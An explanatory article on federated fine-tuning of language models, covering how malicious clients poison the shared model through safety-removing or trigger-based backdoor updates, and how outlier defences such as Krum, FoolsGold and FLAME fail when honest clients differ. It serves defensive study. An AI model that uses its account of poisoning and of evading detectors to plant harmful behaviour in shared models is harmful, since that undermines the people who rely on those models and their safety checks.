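# Detecting malicious clients in federated fine-tuning of language models when honest clients differ

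## Federated fine-tuning and the clients who can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind. Each phone trains the model on its own messages or photos and sends back only the resulting change to the model. Later work applied the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models often need further training, called fine-tuning, to do well in a particular field, and the useful data may be held by hospitals, companies or private users who will not share it. The participants are called clients, and the coordinator that combines their changes is called the server.

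The server has to accept model changes that clients compute from data it cannot inspect. A malicious client can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, or plant a hidden behaviour. The usual defence is to compare the clients' changes and exclude statistical outliers, which works as long as honest clients' changes are similar. But federated training is meant to reach data that no single party holds, so honest clients will usually differ, some of them by a lot.

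### One round of training

Before training starts, the server sends every client a pretrained model. In the scheme that Noh and Baek (2025) describe in *Toward Responsible Federated Large Language Models*, that model stays frozen and only a small set of added parameters is trained. Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current values of the added parameters, $\theta_t$. Each of these clients trains the parameters on its private data for a fixed number of steps and returns the resulting change in their values, called its update, $\Delta\theta$. The server combines the updates to produce the starting values for the next round.

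The standard way to combine them is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, write it for language models in this form:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, \Delta\theta_{k,t}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients taking part in round $t$, and $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds. If two clients take part, one with 900 examples and one with 100, their updates get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The server cannot count the examples itself, so it uses the $n_k$ that each client reports.

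Averaging clients' models works better when they all start the round from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues averaged two small digit-recognition models that had started from different random values, and the averaged model performed poorly. When the two models started from the same values, their average outperformed both of them on the full training set.

Experiments with language models keep the local training short. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) ran 100 rounds with ten clients, three of which took part in each round. Each client held 500 examples and trained for ten steps on batches of 16, so a single update reflected at most 160 examples, a small and noisy sample of the client's data.

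### What the server receives

The added parameters usually come from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers, its weights. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\quad r \ll \min(d,k)$$

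The rank $r$ sets how much room the change has. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so at first the product $BA$ is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. (Hu and colleagues also scale the product by $\alpha/r$. That α has nothing to do with the α that measures differences between clients, below.)

For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, rank 32 means training 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The reduction over a whole model is of the same order. Li and colleagues count 40.0 million trainable parameters out of 6.8 billion, or 0.59%, in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) count 16,777,216 for the same model at rank 32. The total depends on the rank and on which weight matrices get a low-rank pair. In both cases, a client's update is a list of tens of millions of numbers, and a detector has perhaps ten or fifteen such lists to compare.

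With LoRA, if the server averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) aims to reduce this error. Different pairs of matrices can also have the same product. For example, doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged. Two clients can therefore send different matrices that change the model in the same way, and a test on the raw matrices will count that as a difference.

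The server receives all of these updates, along with the identity of the client that sent each one. According to Chen and colleagues, it has no access to the local data and no information about how many clients are compromised or what their goals are. It can run the combined model and check the answers, but a bad answer does not identify the client responsible.

Letting the server see individual updates puts clients' privacy at risk. *TIGER* (2026) explains that updates can contain enough information to reconstruct the text used to compute them. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) shows how a malicious server can recover private data from LoRA gradients by tampering with the model it sends to clients. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates, can reduce this risk, although in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) a dishonest server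 still extracted usable signals from the sum. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) points out that hiding individual updates also often makes robust methods impossible to run. A detector that judges clients one by one therefore needs clients who are willing to show the server their individual updates.

### How honest clients differ

Researchers mostly manufacture the differences, by cutting one dataset into uneven pieces. The common recipe comes from Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. For each simulated client they draw a vector $q$ of class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over such mixtures:

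$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

where $p$ is the overall mix of classes. As α grows without limit, every client gets the same mix. As α approaches zero, each client holds examples of a single class.

This method suits labelled photographs. Instruction data, which pairs requests with answers, often has no obvious classes, so the split needs a substitute for them. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses the "type" field of MetaMathQA, a collection of maths problems, and treats α = 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. A low α makes the proportions of each type uneven across clients, but every client still learns to solve maths problems, so I think this split is best read as mildly heterogeneous, whatever the value of α.

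Clients in different domains differ more. In one of the federations that Li and colleagues built, six honest clients trained on multiple-choice questions from medical board exams and six on maths problems with step-by-step solutions, so the two groups differed in both vocabulary and the form of a good answer. Clients with different types of task can differ even more, as when one trains on code and another on casual chat. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) uses a federation with eight language tasks, one to each client. *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning* (2025) gave four clients four different tasks and found that a single shared LoRA module did significantly worse than separate ones. All four clients were honest, but their updates did not combine well. A single client may also mix several kinds of instruction,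 as *FedWeave* (2026) notes.

Real users differ in all these ways at once. *FedLLM-Bench* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2024) splits four datasets by the people who produced them. One of the resulting federations, Fed-Aya, has 38 clients, each a contributor to a multilingual collection of instructions and answers. They cover eight languages, including English, Chinese, Standard Arabic and Telugu. Together they hold 25,513 examples, an average of 671 each, with a spread of 815 around that average, so a few clients hold a great deal and many hold little. In such a federation, an honest contributor with about a hundred examples in Telugu would send an update based on a small sample in a script that few other clients use, and that update may well differ noticeably from the rest.

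### What attackers want, and what researchers assume

Safety poisoning is the attack that matters most for chatbots. The malicious client trains on harmful requests paired with compliant answers instead of refusals. Ye, Chai and colleagues define the goal as a shared model that behaves harmfully in response to harmful requests and normally otherwise. An ordinary quality check will therefore reveal little wrong with the model.

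A backdoor is a narrower attack, in which the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and the attacker chooses the misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues' test cases include wrong classifications, negative sentiment, refusals of legitimate requests and compliance with harmful ones. A server operator who does not know the trigger can test the model for a long time without seeing the misbehaviour.

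A malicious client's crudest aim is to make the model worse at its task. The client trains on ordinary inputs with wrong targets, such as wrong labels in classification or wrong answers in question answering. This attack resembles carelessness more than the others do, because honest clients also mislabel data.

The distinction between honest and malicious clients is also blurred where safety is concerned. Noh and Baek point out that logs of everyday chatbot conversations can contain hate speech or one-sided political answers that no one put there to do damage. A client who trains on such logs is honest by the usual definition, which requires following the protocol and intending no harm. The server cannot observe intentions. If it excludes this client, the experimenter records a false alarm, even though the exclusion may make the model safer.

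Most studies share a few assumptions. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the server is honest, most clients are honest, and no client can alter the frozen base model. The server also works without the raw data, which *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes as typical in practice. Studies differ in how much freedom they give the attacker. In Li and colleagues' study, malicious clients choose their data but follow the normal training procedure, whereas in Chen and colleagues' study they can also manipulate the optimisation.

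Even when most clients in a federation are honest, most of those sampled in a given round may not be. In the main experiments of Ye, Chai and colleagues, three of the ten clients were malicious and the server sampled three per round. If the server samples at random, at least two of the three sampled clients are malicious in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or about 18% of rounds, and a rule that relies on the majority will favor the malicious clients in those rounds.

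### Measuring detection, and what a false alarm costs

A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious clients it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest clients it flags. A detector that flags two of three malicious clients and two of seven honest ones has a TPR of 67% and an FPR of 29%.

When attackers are rare, a large share of the clients a detector excludes can be honest, even if its FPR is low. In a federation of 100 clients, five of them malicious, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% flags on average 4.75 malicious clients and 4.75 honest ones, so half of the clients it excludes are honest. This problem is easy to miss in experiments where 30% or 40% of the clients are malicious.

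Other measures describe the trained model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For safety poisoning, Li and colleagues use an OpenAI model to classify each answer to a harmful prompt as harmful or not, and they warn that these classifications are approximate. For backdoors, researchers measure the ASR with and without the trigger, and a large gap indicates a working backdoor.

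The MD-Judge score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier rates safe, so higher is better. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *SALAD-Bench*, made the classifier by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open language model, to judge pairs of questions and answers. The score has to be compared with a baseline because it varies with the honest clients' data. With no attacker present, the federation of Ye, Chai and colleagues scored 66.15 when the honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat and 43.27 when they trained on WildChat, both collections of real chatbot conversations. A score of 43 could therefore result from an attack in the first case but be normal in the second. The choice of judge also matters, since a simpler check that searches the answers for set phrases gave the LMSYS-Chat model 82.88.

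None of these safety measures captures what the model loses when the server excludes an honest client. Under FedAvg, an excluded client has a weight of zero, so the shared model can't learn what only that client's data could teach it. Excluding the contributor who writes in Telugu could remove much of the federation's Telugu data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports work by Touat and colleagues in which classical robust methods filtered out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affected minority groups.

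Going easier on unusual clients can also favour clients with bad data. *FedPCA* (2025) found that clients with rare data and clients with mislabelled data both have higher loss (larger prediction errors) than common clients. A method that gave more weight to clients with rare data also gave more to those with mislabelled data, and adding a robust technique reduced the weight of both.

Excluding honest clients can even help the attacker. Suppose all ten clients take part with equal amounts of data, and three of them are malicious. If the server removes two honest clients and no malicious ones, the malicious clients' share of the average rises from 30% to 37.5%.

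## How outlier tests pick out a client

Whether a test removes malicious clients or honest ones depends on what it measures and what its designers assumed about honest clients. Krum, Multi-Krum, DnC and FreqFed exclude some clients' updates. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and residual reweighting keep every client in the calculation but limit how far any of them can move the result. FLAME does both. FoolsGold gives each client a weight, often exactly zero. Only methods that exclude clients have a TPR and an FPR, so the others have to be judged by the final model.

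Most of these methods predate concern about federated training of chatbots. They were tested on classifiers of handwritten digits, photographs, product reviews and network traffic.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed Krum for training one model across many machines. Some of the machines may be "Byzantine", a distributed computing term for participants that can send anything. A single Byzantine machine that knows what the others will send can choose its own vector to put a plain average wherever it likes. Picking the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others is better, but it fails against two colluding machines. One sends a remote vector that shifts the centre of the set, and the other sends a vector at the shifted centre, which is then picked.

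Krum therefore ignores distant vectors. Suppose $n$ clients send updates and the server expects at most $f$ of them to be malicious. For each client $i$, the server finds the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $\Delta\theta_i$ and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \|\Delta\theta_i - \Delta\theta_j\|^2$$

Here $i \to j$ means that client $j$ is one of those nearest neighbours. In each round, the server uses only the update from the client with the lowest score. The method requires $n > 2f + 2$, and the operator has to choose $f$ in advance.

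Using one update out of ten wastes most of the federation's work, so Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways to find them. The server can run Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time, or it can score every update once and take the best $m$. Their proof covered only the repeated version. Nine years later, *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof for the version that scores once, although practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum. Multi-Krum is still in use. The open-source federated learning framework Flower implements it in *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, with one setting for the number of malicious clients and another for the number of updates to select.

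With the common choice $m = n-f$, Multi-Krum excludes exactly $f$ clients in every round, so if no client is malicious, all $f$ exclusions are false alarms.

The original guarantee for Krum assumes that honest clients' vectors are independent draws from a single distribution centred on the true gradient, the direction that would improve the model on everyone's data. It also assumes that these vectors lie close to the true gradient. For seven clients, two of them malicious, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be more than 7.3 times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest vector. Clients with different tasks violate the first assumption and will often violate the second.

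The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), explicitly lists "biases in local datasets" in its abstract as a cause of failure, alongside software bugs and attackers. In a computing cluster, where the operator distributes the data, a machine with a skewed sample really is faulty, but in a federation, a client with a skewed sample may be the only hospital with patients of a certain kind.

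### Seven clients, worked through

For example, suppose each update is a single number, with $n = 7$ and $f = 2$. Each score then uses the $7-2-2 = 3$ nearest neighbours. Five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with a mean of 1. Two malicious clients send 1.9 and 2.1.

| Update | Client | Squared distances to the three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | honest | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.14 |
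| 0.9 | honest | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | honest | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | honest | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | honest | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 1.9 | malicious | 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.64 | 1.17 |
| 2.1 | malicious | 0.04 + 0.81 + 1.00 | 1.85 |

The two malicious clients are close together, so they add only 0.04 to each other's scores, but each score also counts two more neighbours, which have to come from the distant honest group. Krum picks one of the three clients that tie at 0.06. Multi-Krum with $m = 5$ excludes both malicious clients and averages the rest to exactly 1, whereas a plain average of all seven would give 1.29.

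If the honest clients differ, they might send −4, −1, 1, 3 and 6, whose mean is still 1. The malicious clients send the same numbers as before.

| Update | Client | Squared distances to the three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | honest | 9 + 25 + 34.81 | 68.81 |
| −1 | honest | 4 + 8.41 + 9 | 21.41 |
| 1 | honest | 0.81 + 1.21 + 4 | 6.02 |
| 3 | honest | 0.81 + 1.21 + 4 | 6.02 |
| 6 | honest | 9 + 15.21 + 16.81 | 41.02 |
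| 1.9 | malicious | 0.04 + 0.81 + 1.21 | 2.06 |
| 2.1 | malicious | 0.04 + 0.81 + 1.21 | 2.06 |

The two malicious clients now have the best scores, so Krum uses one of their updates as the global update. Multi-Krum with $m = 5$ keeps both malicious updates and excludes the honest clients at −4 and 6, for a TPR of 0% and an FPR of 40%. The updates it keeps average 1.4. The plain average of all the updates is again 1.29, so the server would have come closer to the honest mean without a defence.

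Details of the definition can change which client is selected. Bareilles and colleagues count a client among its own $n-f$ nearest points, which leaves four other neighbours in this example instead of three. The honest client at 1 is then selected because its score is slightly lower than that of the malicious client at 1.9 (10.02 versus 10.47, leaving out a constant factor). Multi-Krum still keeps both malicious clients and drops the clients at −4 and 6.

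Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, observed this problem in real classifiers. In their digit-recognition federation, each of ten honest clients held images of only one digit, while the attackers all held the same mislabelled images. When honest updates varied more than malicious ones, Multi-Krum removed honest clients, even though Fung and colleagues had given it the exact number of attackers, which a real server would not know.

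A better scoring formula would not fully remove the difficulty, because Bareilles and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of any such rule grows with the spread of the honest updates.

### One parameter at a time

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that never score a client as a whole. Under both rules, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median keeps the middle value. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share, β, of the values at each end and averages the rest.

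In the seven-client example with similar honest clients, the median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops two values from each end and averages the rest. Both are slightly above the honest mean of 1 but closer to it than the plain average. With the differing honest clients, the median is 1.9, which is a malicious client's value, and the trimmed mean is (1 + 1.9 + 2.1)/3, or 1.67. Both are now worse than the plain average.

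The server repeats this for each of the millions of parameters in a real update. A client's value can be in the middle for one parameter and at the edge for the next, so the combined update mixes values from many clients, and the server never identifies which client to suspect. These rules are meant to limit how far an extreme value can move the result, and they do. But they also tend to limit the influence of a client with rare data, because its values tend to be at the edge for the parameters where it has something unusual to contribute.

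Yin and colleagues assume that every machine draws its data independently from the same distribution. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, show that the median and Krum can fail without this assumption, even when every client is honest. Suppose an odd number of honest clients each hold +1 or −1, split almost evenly. The mean is close to 0, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues also trained a digit classifier with 20 clients, all honest, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When all clients drew from the same mix, averaging, Krum and the median all reached about 98% accuracy. When the clients' data differed, averaging still reached 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.90% and the median to 80.36%. The Krum and median models had learned the most common digits but largely failed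 to recognize the others.

In *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2019) wanted to keep the minority data that a median discards. Their method also examines the parameters one at a time, but it uses the results to weight each client's whole model.

For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' values and plots them against their rank. It fits a straight line through the points with a repeated median, which takes the median slope from each point to all the others and then the median of those medians. The server divides each value's vertical distance from the line, called its residual, by the typical size of the residuals and converts the result into a confidence. The confidence is 1 for values near the line and falls as the distance grows. If it drops below a small threshold, the server sets it to zero and replaces the value with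 the one the line predicts.

The server then adds up each client's confidences over all parameters. A simple sum would be easy to exploit, since an attacker who trained honestly and then pushed 10% of the parameters to extreme values would still get about 90% of the possible confidence. Fu and colleagues therefore give more weight to parameters on which the confidences vary a lot between clients. The final model is a weighted average of all the clients' models, so no client is formally excluded, though one can end up with very little weight.

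With the similar honest clients, the line passes exactly through the five honest values and predicts 1.3 and 1.4 for the two highest ranks. The malicious clients' residuals are 0.6 and 0.7, and the honest clients' residuals are zero. With the differing clients, the honest client at −4 has the largest residual, 2.4, and the malicious client at 1.9 has the smallest, 0.1. A single parameter is a harsh test for a method that adds up evidence over millions, but adding up helps only if honest clients do not repeatedly have extreme values on the same parameters.

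### When similarity is the warning sign

Krum gives its best scores to clients whose updates are close to other clients' updates, whereas FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues propose, reduces the weight of such clients. It targets sybils, which are multiple accounts that one attacker controls. Sybils share a goal, so their updates should point in similar directions, while updates from honest clients with different data should point in different directions. The server doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers, and in one test Fung and colleagues used 990 sybils and ten honest clients.

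The server keeps a running sum of each client's updates because a single round of training on small batches is noisy. It then computes the cosine similarity between every pair of sums, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an attacker gains nothing by scaling an update up or down. Fung and colleagues compare only the output-layer parameters that matter most to the model's predictions. LoRA usually leaves the output layer frozen, so this step has no direct counterpart in language model fine-tuning.

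An honest client can resemble a sybil by chance, and FoolsGold has a step called pardoning for this case. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to anyone. If $v_j$ is higher than $v_i$, the server multiplies the similarity between the two by $v_i/v_j$ when it judges client $i$. Each client's provisional weight $a_i$ is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server rescales these weights so that the largest is 1, and then stretches them:

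$$a_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5\right)$$

It cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The setting $\kappa$ controls how sharp the stretch is.

If two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 and an honest client has a similarity of 0.4 to each of them, FoolsGold's pardoning step reduces the honest client's 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.4/0.95, or 0.17. Its provisional weight is therefore 0.83, while each sybil's is 0.05. Rescaling changes these weights to 1 and 0.06. With κ = 1, the value that Fung and colleagues used, the stretch changes the sybils' weights to −2.25, and the cut-off then sets them to zero. At this κ, any rescaled weight below about 0.38 becomes zero and any above about 0.62 becomes 1, so FoolsGold often excludes clients instead of just reducing their weights.

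FoolsGold did worst in the tests with only one attacker, where no second attacker was sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with a method such as Multi-Krum.

FoolsGold can also fail when honest clients are alike. Fu and colleagues split CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, among ten clients with a Dirichlet α of 0.9, so that every client had all the classes in different amounts. With no attackers, FedAvg reached 88.96% accuracy and FoolsGold 9.70%, about the same as guessing. On product reviews with two classes, also without attackers, FedAvg reached 91.81% and FoolsGold 50.79%. Fu and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 failure to honest clients being similar enough to pass for sybils. Fung and colleagues had reported attack rates below 1% for every mix of shared and separate data they tried, but a defence can keep the attack rate low while also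 suppressing honest clients.

FoolsGold's assumption suits a federation of very different clients better than Krum's does, but two honest hospitals that treat the same patients could still be mistaken for attackers. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, starting from the observation that malicious clients agree with one another more than honest clients do.

### Directions and clusters

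DnC looks for outliers in the set of updates as a whole. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the method uses singular value decomposition to detect and remove attackers. Like Multi-Krum, it needs the number of attackers in advance. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the updates vary most, and a spectral test looks for clients that lie far out along them. This works if the attack is the main difference between clients. In the federation of six medical and six mathematical clients described earlier, the direction of greatest variation might instead separate medicine from mathematics.

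Clustering avoids that requirement. Some earlier methods always split the clients into two groups and discarded the smaller, which removes honest clients whenever there is no attack. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) instead uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points that are close together, determines the number of groups from the data, and leaves stray points unassigned.

In each round, the server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients and runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of $n/2+1$. With ten clients, a cluster needs at least six members, and the server excludes every client outside it. Some malicious clients are still expected to get through, since an attacker can train an update to resemble honest ones, so two further steps limit the damage.

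The first of these is clipping. The server measures how far each client has moved from the current shared model and takes the median distance, $S_t$, over all clients, including those it has just excluded. It shrinks any longer update to that length. If the median is 2, an update of length 6 shrinks to a third of its size. The server then averages the remaining clients with equal weights, because a client could lie about how much data it has. Finally it adds random Gaussian noise to the averaged model, with a standard deviation of

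$$\sigma = \frac{S_t}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where ε and δ are settings borrowed from differential privacy, a method for hiding individual records. The noise is meant to wash out what remains of a backdoor. More noise does this more thoroughly and also does more harm to the model, so the clustering and clipping are there partly to keep the noise small.

Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023), in *FreqFed*, apply the discrete cosine transform to each client's update, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of low-frequency and high-frequency waves. The server keeps only the low-frequency coefficients, about an eighth of the total for a square matrix. LoRA's matrices are long and thin, so the procedure needs adapting. The server then compares clients by the cosine distance between their coefficients, clusters them with HDBSCAN, averages the updates in the largest cluster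 and excludes the rest. Fereidooni and colleagues reason that most of the energy in a network's weights is in the low frequencies, that networks learn those frequencies first, and that a backdoor should therefore change them.

FLAME and FreqFed both assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and both say that their method works whatever the distribution of the honest clients' data. But the clustering step also seems to require the honest clients' updates to be close together. If six honest clients work on medicine and six on mathematics, and the two groups' updates are far apart, neither group is big enough to form a cluster under FLAME's rule. FreqFed keeps the largest cluster, so if the honest clients split into many small groups, a few malicious clients with a common goal could form the largest one.

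## Theory: what differences among honest clients do to detection

Most outlier tests score each client's update and exclude the clients whose scores pass a threshold. Such a test catches fewer malicious clients when the honest scores vary more, and a simple model shows roughly how fast its power falls.

### How spread weakens a test

Suppose that honest clients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that malicious clients' scores have the same spread but a mean of 3. The server accepts an FPR of 5%, so it sets its threshold at 1.645σ. The TPR is then

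$$\mathrm{TPR} = 1 - \Phi\left(1.645 - \frac{3}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With 90 honest and 10 malicious clients, the expected results are:

| σ | TPR | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Malicious share of flagged clients | Malicious share of remaining clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9.1 | 4.5 | 67% | 1.0% |
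| 3 | 26% | 2.6 | 4.5 | 37% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 13% | 1.3 | 4.5 | 22% | 9.3% |

At σ = 6, the server excludes nearly six clients but lowers the malicious share only from 10% to 9.3%. It could catch more attackers by lowering the threshold, but a TPR of 91% would mean an FPR of 64% at σ = 3 and 80% at σ = 6.

The table also assumes that the server knows σ. If the server tunes the threshold on clients that are similar to one another (σ = 1) and then uses it on clients with σ = 3, it will flag 29% of the honest clients (26 of 90) and 67% of the malicious ones.

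Averaging a client's scores over several rounds reduces only the spread caused by random sampling. If honest scores vary because each update reflects a small random sample of the client's data, averaging over nine rounds cuts the spread to a third. That would reduce σ from 3 to 1 and restore the TPR of 91%. But if the scores vary because clients hold different data, averaging does not remove the differences, since they are the same in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues make the same point about batch size. Larger batches make honest updates more alike when all clients draw from the same distribution, but not when each client holds different classes.

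An attacker can also go unnoticed more easily when honest clients differ more. *ProDiGy* (2025) attributes this to gaps between honest clients' gradients caused by differences in their data.

In this model, σ depends on the choice of score as well as on the clients. Two honest clients, one training on medicine and the other on mathematics, may be far apart in raw distance but close together on some other measure. A detector could keep its power in a very mixed federation if it used a measure that brings honest clients close together while malicious clients still stand out.

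### The same update in two worlds

However, no score can identify a malicious client whose update is identical to one that an honest client might have sent. Suppose nine clients each send the number 0 and a tenth sends 10. If all ten are honest and the tenth has rare data, the server should use the mean of all ten, which is 1, but if the tenth is malicious, the server should use the mean of the other nine, which is 0.

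The server receives the same ten numbers in both worlds, so any fixed rule returns the same result in both. The correct result is 1 if everyone is honest and 0 if the last client is malicious, so every fixed rule errs by at least 0.5 in one of the two worlds. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected errors in the two worlds still add up to at least 1.

A detector is therefore equally likely to flag the last client in both worlds. If it catches the attacker 90% of the time, it also excludes the honest client with rare data 90% of the time.

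Karimireddy and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound on the error of any training algorithm. They measure the differences between honest clients by how far their gradients are from the honest average:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \|\nabla f_i(\theta) - \nabla f(\theta)\|^2 \le \zeta^2 \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest clients, $f_i$ is the loss on client $i$'s data, and $f$ is the average of the honest clients' losses. Let δ be the largest fraction of clients that may be malicious. For any algorithm that does not know which clients are honest, there are loss functions that satisfy this condition and leave the final model with an error of at least

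$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(\hat\theta)\|^2 \ge \Omega(\delta\zeta^2)$$

Ω means "at least a constant times". The gradient of $f$ is zero at the best possible model, so the bound measures how far from that model the algorithm must stop. The bound holds even for well-behaved loss functions that are smooth and bowl-shaped with a single minimum. The bound does not depend on how long the algorithm runs or how many gradients the clients compute.

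The ten clients above are a case of this construction, with δ = 0.1 and ζ² = 10. The proof's constant is 1/4, so the bound on the squared error is 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.25, which corresponds to an error of 0.5. The bound is proportional to the malicious fraction δ and to ζ², so doubling the typical distance between honest clients quadruples it. It is zero if there are no malicious clients or if all honest clients have the same gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues also give an algorithm whose error shrinks to the same order, δζ², so the bound cannot be much improved without further assumptions.

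### When the malicious share is too large for any method

The ζ² condition requires a single limit on the differences between honest clients that holds in every state of the model. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that even simple regression can violate it. In the paper's example, two honest clients train a model that is a single number θ. One client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. The average gradient is θ/2, and the mean squared distance from it is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does.

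They use a condition called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity instead:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \|\nabla f_i(\theta) - \nabla f(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2$$

$G$ limits the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, as it is when the shared model is at its best for the honest clients as a group. $B$ (unrelated to LoRA's matrix $B$) limits how fast the disagreement grows with the size of the average gradient. The regression example satisfies the condition with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$. Setting $B = 0$ gives the earlier condition, with $G$ in place of ζ.

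With $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a limited error only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

The right-hand side is the breakdown point, the malicious share at which guarantees stop being possible. Below it, the excess loss ε that the algorithm can guarantee is still at least

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{G^2}{8\mu} \times \frac{\delta}{1-(2+B^2)\,\delta}$$

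where δ is the malicious share $f/n$ and μ measures how strongly the average loss curves around its minimum. For 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the two formulas give:

| B | Breakdown point | Factor multiplying G²/8μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 12% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 9% | no guarantee possible |

An honest majority therefore does not guarantee a useful model. At $B = 3$, 90 honest clients are too few against 10 malicious ones. The error also rises steeply just before the breakdown point.

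The proof again constructs two worlds that the server cannot tell apart. Both contain a small group of clients whose losses have their minimum at some distant point, an equally small group whose losses have their minimum at zero, and a large group whose losses are almost flat with a minimum at zero. The worlds differ in which of the two small groups is malicious. Because the large group's losses are nearly flat, the small honest group largely determines where the best model lies. If the malicious share is at or above the breakdown point, the distant minimum can be arbitrarily far away without violating the dissimilarity condition, so the error in one of the two worlds is unbounded.

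Allouah and colleagues also observed an early breakdown in practice. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding examples of a single digit, and added one to nine malicious clients. Four robust rules, including Krum and the median, failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. Earlier theory could not explain these failures because it had put the limit at one half.

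*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) derives a tight lower bound under the same condition from an example with only two honest clients. The aggregation rule in that example meets the formal definition of robustness, but using it is equivalent to training on a different loss function from the one the honest clients share. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) tracks how the differences between honest gradients change during training. For regression with a sufficiently good aggregation rule, it derives a convergence bound that holds whenever fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The worst case over all loss functions can therefore be much worse than the typical case for a particular kind of model.

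### What robustness costs in computation

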